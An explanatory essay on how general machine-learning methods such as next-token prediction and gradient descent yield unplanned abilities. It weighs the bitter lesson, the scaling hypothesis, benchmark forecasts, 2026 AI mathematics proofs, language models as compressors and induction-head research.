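# Why general machine-learning methods have produced unexpected capabilities, and whether easy improvements remain

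## Training, loss, compute and what makes a method general

In machine learning, programmers supply examples and a procedure for learning from them instead of writing the rules of a task by hand. For a long time, people who applied it to language built roughly one system per task. For example, they would label a few thousand film reviews as positive or negative and train a program to label new ones. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, dates the change to 2019, when researchers began typing questions into programs that had learned only to predict the next word of a text. The predicted words often contained the answer. A handful of general methods, applied at a much larger scale, now produce systems that translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems. Two open questions are why such general methods produce abilities that nobody designed,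 and whether large, easy improvements to them remain to be found.

### A network as a function with adjustable weights

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. It is made of many small units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes on a single number. The weights start at small random values, and training changes them. The weights and a second set of adjustable numbers, called biases, are the network's parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

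A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Most English words are a single token, while words in other languages are more often split. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German example of 12 words, three of them for *Energieinhalt* ("energy content"). To write text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the network again.

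### One step of gradient descent

Jurafsky and Martin use the input "So long and thanks for" and, for simplicity, a vocabulary of four tokens. The network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four. "All" gets a probability of about 44%.

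Suppose the training text continues with "all". The loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it, which is −ln 0.443, or 0.81. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.51. The loss is zero when the network gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This is why people describe loss as average surprise at the next token. "Surprise" is a technical term here, unrelated to whether the model surprised its builders.

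Training now has to change the weights so that the loss falls. For each weight there is a slope: how much the loss would rise if the weight went up a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every weight a short distance against its own slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a number that the engineer picks. If it is too high, the steps overshoot; if it is too low, training takes far too long. *Logistic Regression*, another chapter of the same textbook, derives the slope for this kind of output, and it is pleasantly simple. Take the predicted probability, subtract the true one (1 for the token that actually came next, 0 for the rest), and multiply by the input to the weight. Let each token have a single weight and let the input be 1, so that weight and score are the same number. With a learning rate of 0.5 (much larger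 than real training uses), one step looks like this:

| Next token | Weight before | Probability before | Slope | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.200 | 0.443 | −0.557 | 1.478 | 0.543 |
| the | 0.900 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.736 | 0.258 |
| your | 0.100 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.026 | 0.127 |
| that | −0.500 | 0.081 | 0.081 | −0.540 | 0.072 |

The loss on "all" has dropped from 0.81 to 0.61. A real network has a far larger vocabulary and many layers of weights, so backpropagation calculates the slopes layer by layer, starting from the output. Engineers also average the slopes over a batch of examples before changing the weights, because single examples move them erratically. But training still repeats the same basic step an enormous number of times.

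*microgpt*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026, fits the essentials of training and running a small language model into 200 lines of Python. In his words, "Everything else is just efficiency." A reader quoted the results from his guide in the discussion of b44's *Microgpt is a GPT you can visualize in the browser*. Random guessing among 27 possible tokens has a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the loss is around 2.37, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

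Two features of this procedure help explain why it can be used so widely. First, the correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything and almost any text can serve as training material. Second, the update rule needs only a loss and a slope, so it would work equally well on images or sound.

Gradient descent will find the lowest loss for simple models like the classifier in *Logistic Regression*, because their loss has only one minimum. For networks with several layers, it has no such guarantee and can settle at a poor solution. People found out by trying it that it works as well as it does on very large networks.

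### Data and compute

A network can lower its loss on the training text partly by memorising it, so developers get a better measure of its ability from a test set, which is text or questions they kept out of training. Many test sets are also public benchmarks. MMLU, one of the most common, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, including medicine and law.

Jurafsky and Martin name three main factors behind a model's performance: the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the training compute. Formulas that relate these quantities to loss are called scaling laws. Training compute is counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the network forward and four to compute the gradients. Llama 3.1 405B trained on over 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵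 operations.

Inference compute is what the finished model uses to produce an answer. Inference needs only the forward run, so the same model uses about 800 billion operations per token, and an answer ten times as long takes about ten times as much compute. Developers pay for training once and for inference on every request, so, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, they often train a smaller model for longer instead of building the largest one the training budget allows.

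### The stages that make a current model

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly web pages that the developers have filtered to remove duplicates and junk. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not necessarily helpful. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce some early failures, including one in which a GPT model given "Translate to French: The small dog" continued with "The small dog crossed the road."

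Fine-tuning addresses this. Instruction tuning continues training with the same loss and gradient descent, but on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. The exact choice of tasks may not matter much. The model seems to learn to follow instructions in general, a small example of a narrow-looking procedure having a broad effect.

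Reinforcement learning then trains the model on whole responses. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so. The chosen response can be wrong. In one published pair, it falsely claims that Americans call all bottled foods "smoothies", but such data still seems to help as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks where a program can check the result. For example, the model attempts a word problem about slices of pizza, the program checks whether each answer is 48, and training makes the attempts that reached 48 more probable.

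Training stages do not always follow a single sequence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company starts from one base model and trains separate experts for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to match the experts' probabilities on text that the single model generates.

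After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model runs inside a harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent as a loop that uses a model plus tools, memory and feedback from its surroundings, and the harness as the software scaffold that manages context, tools, prompts and state. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, uses "harness" in much the same way. The model outputs text that names an action, such as a search for "Front Row". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the input, and the model predicts the next tokens from there. If the search finds nothing, the harness adds the failure message instead, and the model may then output a better search. The model can also pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning, but this changes no weights and doesn't last beyond the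 conversation.

So a product can improve because its weights changed or because its harness did, and a user will usually be unable to tell which.

### General methods and general systems

"General" gets attached to at least three different things, and arguments about AI progress often slide between them.

A general method is a learning or search procedure, such as gradient descent, that works across many tasks with little task-specific design.

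A general method can produce a system that does only one thing. The classifier in *Logistic Regression* counts the positive and negative words in a review and outputs the probability that the review is favourable. Training it on more reviews would never enable it to translate a sentence. It has three parameters, which all start at 0. In the chapter's example, one step of gradient descent on a favourable review with three positive words and two negative ones raises all three to small positive values. The weight on negative words should have gone down, and it would take some unfavourable reviews to correct it.

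The final DeepSeek-V4 model is a trained system with general abilities, since one set of weights handles mathematics, code and instructions. DeepSeek trained each of the expert models behind it for one domain, but they all started from the same broadly pretrained base and presumably kept much of its general ability. The difference between a specialised system and a general one is therefore a matter of degree.

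Keeping these apart matters because evidence about one is weak evidence about another. A company could use gradient descent, an extremely general method, to train a thousand separate classifiers, none of which would have general abilities. The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the pattern in which general methods that exploit more computation beat hand-built expertise. It is also a claim about methods, and would hold even if each task needed its own network.

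People do not always know how general a method is when they invent it. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, began as a tool for machine translation and turned out to work well for many other tasks.

### Surprise and easy improvements

It is hard to tell from that history alone whether the transformer's wider success was a surprise. Its inventors had an aim, but that doesn't mean they predicted it would be useless for everything else. To check whether a result was surprising, one needs to compare it with a forecast stated beforehand or with evidence of what the builders expected. Without either, "unexpected" describes little more than an onlooker's astonishment. A result that falls well short of a confident forecast also counts as a surprise in this sense.

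A capability can be undesigned without being unexpected. Nobody writes translation rules into a language model, but a developer who trains one today expects it to translate.

An easy improvement, or low-hanging fruit, is one that is large relative to the research effort it takes. Chain-of-thought prompting looks like a good candidate. When researchers added worked reasoning steps to the examples in a prompt, models produced similar steps and answered difficult reasoning problems better, without retraining. But ideas like this look easier in hindsight than they were to find. The research effort includes failed attempts, which are rarely published, so any tally of past easy improvements probably understates the effort they took.

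Whether easy improvements remain is a separate question from whether giving a known recipe more compute and data will keep helping. Scaling up in this way requires no new idea, only money and a recipe that keeps working at larger scales. Karpathy, in notes that an investors' forum reposted as *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026), describes a developer as optimising a whole family of models "controlled by a single dial", which is compute. If the small models in the family improve in a regular way as compute increases, the developer has some grounds for paying to train the big one.

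The question about discoveries is whether a modest amount of research can still find changes to the recipe that get much more out of the same compute. The answer can differ from the answer about scaling. Extra compute could keep improving models for years after researchers had tried every easy idea, in which case progress would track spending. Or the gains from extra compute could shrink while a small team finds a better training method in a few months. In practice, developers increase compute and change the recipe at the same time, so a new model's score reflects both, and separating them takes experiments that hold one fixed while the other varies.

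## General methods against specialised systems, and results against forecasts

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods eventually outperform others by a large margin, mainly because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the amount of computation they have now, and on a fixed budget, adding expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that can't.

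Suppose a hand-built system scores 60 on a test and gains 1 point each time computation doubles, while a general system scores 40 and gains 5. After four doublings the hand-built system still leads by 64 to 60. After five they are level at 65, and with further doublings the general system leads. The hand-built system is therefore the better choice for a project that ends before the fifth doubling. The argument for general methods holds only if they improve faster with computation and computation keeps growing long enough for them to overtake.

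The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game and were dismayed, and some objected that people did not play by "brute force". Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that the winning programs also played against themselves and learned to judge positions. Sutton names search and learning as the two techniques that seem able to use any amount of computation.

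His other two cases come from perception. In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech-recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and they lost to statistical models that used less of this knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, researchers once designed detectors for edges and other features by hand. Modern neural networks have replaced these detectors and build in only convolution and a few invariances.

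But convolution is also built-in knowledge. It applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, which makes sense because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. The 1997 chess program, IBM's Deep Blue, also rated positions with a formula that chess experts had helped to tune. So the lesson is about how much knowledge to build in, and it gives designers little help in choosing the amount. It also sets no deadline for "in the long run", so its defenders can always answer a specialised system's success by asking for more time.

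When the economist Brad DeLong reposted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), he accepted that scaling up had kept outperforming the alternatives, but asked which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for this to continue. Chess and Go suit these methods very well because the rules are exact, the winner is clear, and a program can generate as many practice games as the computing budget allows.

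### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a more recent test. Contestants get six problems, worth 42 points in total, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first translated the problems into formal languages that software could check. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, which earned a silver-medal score one point short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems.

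A year later, general language models did better. An advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35, the minimum for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's.

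This looks like a rapid case of the bitter lesson, although AlphaProof is a poor example of the kind of system that the lesson says will lose. It was specialised, but it learned by reinforcement learning and searched for proofs, and learning and search are the two methods that Sutton recommends. AlphaGeometry 2 fits better, because it combined a language model with a hand-written engine for geometric deduction. Formal systems were also still improving, and the start-up Harmonic reported a gold-level result with one in the same summer of 2025. The olympiad results show fairly clearly that a general model could now skip translating problems into a formal language without performing worse.

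### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is a harder case for the lesson because its 2020 version contains a lot of domain knowledge. This DeepMind program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. It compares the protein with related ones from other species, since two positions that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in the folded shape. It also considers positions three at a time when updating its estimates for each pair, because the distances between three points have to form a possible triangle.

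Built-in knowledge probably helped AlphaFold because training data was limited. AlphaFold's training drew on about 170,000 known protein structures, which laboratories had taken decades to measure. A Go program can generate more training data by playing new games, but getting more measured structures required more laboratory work. When examples are scarce and expensive, built-in knowledge can substitute for more examples.

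AlphaFold 3, from 2024, arguably gives the lesson some support, because it dropped much of the special geometry. It places atoms by diffusion, a general technique, also used in image generators, in which a network learns to turn random noise into realistic data. But it's still a system for one scientific field.

AI companies disagree about how far to rely on general methods. *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, calls the company "bitter lesson-pilled". OpenAI is betting that a single model trained to do everything will also be the strongest at each particular job. DeepMind has done well with specialised models, but its "co-scientist", released in May 2026, uses several copies of the general Gemini model to propose and refine hypotheses. Many people saw that as a change of course, though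 the head of DeepMind's science team calls it an expansion.

The same article describes preliminary work led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on questions and answers about protein folding. The model improved at spatial, graph, scientific and general reasoning. If the result holds up, it would be an advantage for general models, since training in one field would help in others. The work does not show that Qwen can predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold.

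Specialised systems can also require little data and computing power. Héloïse Stevance, a physicist at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that she trained a supernova detector on her laptop with 15,000 examples. A frontier model might eventually outperform it, but an astronomer who needs to find supernovae has no reason to wait for one.

### The scaling hypothesis

Sutton claimed that general methods eventually beat specialised ones, but not that researchers had already found the right general methods. He has since doubted that language models are the answer. The stronger claim, that the right methods had been found, came in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a text predictor with 175 billion parameters that could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. It was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, but had much the same design.

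In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, scale matters a great deal but people still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

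The hypothesis made one fairly precise prediction, which was that loss would keep falling along the same curve. Gwern used a formula from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3:

loss = 2.57 × (training compute)^−0.048

Compute here is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. With 1,000 times as much compute, the loss would be about 1.24. He also thought models with trillions of parameters would be affordable and useful.

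He could say much less about what such models would be able to do. He answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody else who did. He thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, which would have given some idea of how much ability a given fall in loss brings, but the comparison seems to mix base-2 and natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 in natural logarithms, so the fall was closer to a quarter, which if anything makes the change in ability more striking.

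Gwern was surprised himself, because he had expected the curve to start bending by about 100 billion parameters. When he first became interested in AI, in 2004, he had thought that advocates of scaling were doing numerology. He was also wrong to think it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. In a follow-up two years later, he listed several organisations that had built their own GPT-3s, and DeepMind and Google Brain were by then prioritising scaling.

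Progress since 2020 is good evidence that scale matters, but it does not clearly favour either the strong hypothesis or the weak one. As well as enlarging GPT-3, developers added instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and a believer in the weak version can count each of these as a missing piece.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts recorded in advance are better evidence of what a field expected than one writer's surprise. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They predicted a score of 12.7% by the end of June 2022. That month Google announced a model called Minerva that scored 50.3%, a level the forecasters had expected in about 2025.

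The forecasters also underestimated progress on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, predicting 57.1% when the best model reached 67.5%. But they did not underestimate progress everywhere, as they were too optimistic about making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. Their largest error was on a task where a general text predictor, Minerva, performed best. Google made Minerva by further training a language model on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, without changing the model's design.

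More recent forecasts seem to err in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that the median expert it surveyed was probably underestimating progress substantially.

The steepest rise came on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between the two results, Epoch issued a corrected edition with 43 problems, after errors were found in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the correction cannot explain much of the rise. Even if errors had caused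 42% of correct answers to be marked wrong in 2025, the true score would have been below 10%. The result shows very fast progress, but without a forecast from 2025, it is unclear how surprising it should have been.

### The 2026 mathematics manuscripts

Unlike benchmark questions, open problems have no answer key. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions to the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI model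 had reached, provided it survived further scrutiny.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Some of the writing is nearly useless to a human reader. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

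The main safeguard is Lean, a programming language in which people or models can write proofs that software checks step by step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon after the release. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians care about, and "verified" in a headline can refer to either check.

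A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, has had the clearest outside check of any it has made since October. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved that the theory "exists", meaning that it has a firm mathematical basis. Five external physicists convened by OpenAI compared the Lean statement with the real problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to understand the 1,147-page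 written proof fully, and that OpenAI had not released it. The proof covers only the first half of the prize problem. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten thinks ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If so, the model contributed labour more than new ideas, which is still useful if labour was the bottleneck.

Other claims had passed fewer checks. OpenAI said in October that it had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm must be on certain logic problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reported that three complexity theorists would lead the review. On 23 November OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic's proof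 passed three independently written checking programs, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

A day later OpenAI claimed that the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices must grow at least as fast as n^2.25. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's computation. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reported that a mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, claims the best possible exponent is 2. If both claims are about the same kind of calculation, at least one is wrong.

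The matrix paper also contains the best candidate for a result that the system's builders did not expect. Its abstract mentions a consequence for circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different, which is that the number of steps must grow faster than the list. Researchers had looked for such a limit for decades. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), outside researchers spotted the result's importance, which OpenAI seems to have missed. One of them, Ryan Williams of MIT, said the field had treated such problems as essentially a black hole since the early 1970s.

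The most famous claim came from Anthropic, whose mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers within a day.

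Two Hindustan Times articles differ on how much that settled. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists have certified the proof. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis. Both can be true if the specialists certified only the code. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

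Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a version of the problem that he understood. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already been circulating a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, for months before the announcement. Mathematicians are still checking that draft.

These results favour general models over specialised ones, but the general models had help from a very specialised tool, the formal checker. In 2024 the checker was part of a separate kind of system that competed with language models. By late 2026 language models were writing the proofs and the checker was catching their mistakes.

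### Misses in the other direction, and selection

Some forecasts have been too early. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the expected date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later, to August 2028, even though progress on benchmarks was very fast that year. This may be partly because the question requires a single system to pass a set of tests that includes a long Turing test and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A model can improve greatly at mathematics without getting closer to passing these tests.

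Products can also arrive later than planned. Apple announced a more personal version of its assistant Siri in June 2024 and postponed it in March 2025. A late product is weaker evidence than a missed benchmark forecast, because a company can have a capable model and still struggle to make it reliable enough to sell.

Sutton picked four fields in which general methods won, but he did not count the general methods that failed, such as the General Problem Solver of the 1950s, a search program that could solve puzzles but not much beyond them. Gwern took more account of such failures, noting that researchers have devised many "universal" algorithms that solve intelligence in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Generality alone predicts very little about whether a method will succeed, so a fair test of the bitter lesson would have to list the general methods before anyone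 knew which of them would scale.

Forecasts have the same problem on a smaller scale. People still cite the MATH forecast because it missed by so much, but hardly anyone mentions that image classifiers did worse than predicted in the same exercise.

OpenAI's October release is unusual because the company disclosed how many problems it tried. It tried about 4,000, according to Techno-Science, and published 372 groups of results, or roughly one for every 11 problems. Each selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of intensive computation in ChatGPT Pro on average. That average leaves out the problems that produced nothing worth publishing. If those took as long as the successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computation for each published group.

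## How learning to predict text produces many skills

Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to translate or to add, yet it could do some of both. Much of the explanation is that training lowers the loss, a single number measuring how poorly the model predicts text, and a wide variety of skills can help lower it.

### What it takes to lower the loss

Written out for a text of N tokens, the loss is:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenₜ | token₁, …, tokenₜ₋₁)

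Take three texts that each stop just before the last word:

1. "Le chat dort sur la chaise" means "The cat is sleeping on the …
2. 37 + 48 = …
3. Let m and n be odd. Then m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1, so m + n = 2(a + b + 1), which is …

The missing words are "chair", "85" and "even". A model that knows English but no French would have to spread its probability over "floor", "sofa", "bed" and many others. A model that can't add might guess evenly among a hundred numbers. In the proof, a model that tends to repeat earlier words would favour "odd". With invented but plausible probabilities (and treating 85 as one token), the losses look like this:

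| Next token | Probability without the skill | Loss | Probability with the skill | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 5% | 3.00 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 85 | 1% | 4.61 | 90% | 0.11 |
| even | 20% | 1.61 | 90% | 0.11 |

A model has to learn these skills more or less separately, since learning the word "chaise" does not help it add, even though training stores them all in the same weights. Learning part of a skill also improves its predictions. A model that can add only the last digits can narrow the answer to the ten numbers ending in 5, which lowers the loss on "85" from 4.61 to 2.30. Gradient descent can therefore improve the model's addition before the model can do the whole sum.

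However, learning a rare skill barely lowers a model's average loss. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by only 0.000045. A model can therefore gain an entire skill while its loss falls by too little to see on a graph.

Gwern sketched the order in which a model would learn, measuring loss in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies and spaces lowers the loss to about 5, spelling to 3 or 4, and associations between words to just under 3. By about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense, and each further improvement is smaller and harder to get. In a sentence about why Janelle ate some ice cream, always choosing "she" instead of guessing between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits. Closing much of the remaining gap would then require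 things like remembering that a character has died or that ice cream doesn't melt in a freezer.

This argument is about what an excellent predictor would need to be able to do. It does not show that gradient descent on a finite network, with a finite amount of text, will ever produce one. Gwern admitted that the argument had never convinced him by itself. The necessary text might not exist, or a model might fill its capacity with surface facts. GPT-3's results persuaded him more than the theory had.

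### Prediction as compression

Predicting a text well and compressing it well are mathematically the same problem. A compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to more likely content, and the ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. The loss is the same formula with a different base for the logarithm. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", an ideal code uses 1.2 bits for "all", which had a probability of 44%, and 3.6 bits for "that", which had 8%.

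Arithmetic coding compresses a whole message to within about two bits of the ideal length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the coder keeps only the range from 0 to 0.45. After "A", the model gives "I" a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps 60% of that range, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the range in the same way. At the end, the coder writes a short binary fraction inside the final range. The receiver recovers the letters by running the same model and making the same divisions. Better predictions leave a wider range, which takes fewer digits to identify.

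Delétang and colleagues used this method to turn language models into compressors. They tested them on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Their largest model, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, had trained on text from websites, code repositories and books. For comparison, they ran gzip, a general compressor, along with PNG, which is made for images, and FLAC, which is made for audio. Compressed sizes, as a percentage of the original, were:

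| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. By either set of figures, a text model compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC.

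The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and the speech, even though it had the same objective as Chinchilla. Learning to predict text therefore does not automatically produce a general predictor. Chinchilla did better largely because it adapted to each piece of data. Its compression improved as it processed more of a piece, with no change to its weights.

Chinchilla is impractical for storing photographs because the compression figures leave out the model itself, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for ordinary compressors. It also generated poor images despite compressing them well. Given the left half of an image, it produced an incoherent right half, though the result was less noisy than gzip's.

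### Learning from the prompt

Chinchilla's adaptation to images is a case of in-context learning, which became widely known through OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. Researchers put a few solved examples and a new question into the prompt, then scored the model's continuation, a method they called few-shot learning. GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in the test, about 80% of the three-digit ones, and about 10% of the five-digit ones. It scored 65% on SAT analogy questions, compared with an average of 57% for college applicants. Its accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 64% with no examples to 71% with several dozen.

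OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit additions in its test and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 had probably not just memorised the answers. But its abilities were uneven, and it did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

A few examples in a prompt can show a model that it should use French, but they can't teach it the language. Few-shot scores therefore mix new learning with the retrieval of things learned in pretraining. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler measure of in-context learning that doesn't require choosing particular tasks: how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. A model that makes good use of what it has already read should predict later tokens better.

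They traced much of this improvement to a small circuit. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head gives each earlier position a score and copies information mainly from the high-scoring ones. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a story about the Dursleys has mentioned them once and has now reached the second "Durs". With the name split into "Durs" and "leys" for simplicity, the circuit works like this:

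1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "leys" now carries a record that "Durs" came before it.
2. At the second "Durs", a head in a later layer gives a high score to any position with a record of "Durs" before it. That is the position of the first "leys".
3. The same head copies "leys" from there and raises its score as the next token.

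The second head, called an induction head, works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training, so it uses a simple algorithm rather than a memorised list of phrases. It also makes predictable mistakes. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" more than once before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting that first "Potter" as their induction heads formed.

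Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the later token about one and a half times the probability it gives the earlier one. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot link two heads in sequence, showed no such jump and developed no induction heads. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could use information about the previous token, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers eliminated nearly all of their in-context learning.

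For their largest models, the researchers' only evidence was the coincidence in timing and some examples, and for some models they had only 15 snapshots of training. They note that models may learn to combine layers in general at this point, which could produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. Their measured gap of 0.4 was also about the same in models of many sizes, although larger models are much better few-shot learners. The measure therefore does not capture most of what makes GPT-3 better than GPT-2 at picking up a task.

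*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct test, which switched off all the induction heads in pretrained language models and had the models predict artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. One with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, and switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that induction heads matter in real language models, though 3 billion parameters is small, and predicting artificial sequences is very different from translating or writing a proof.

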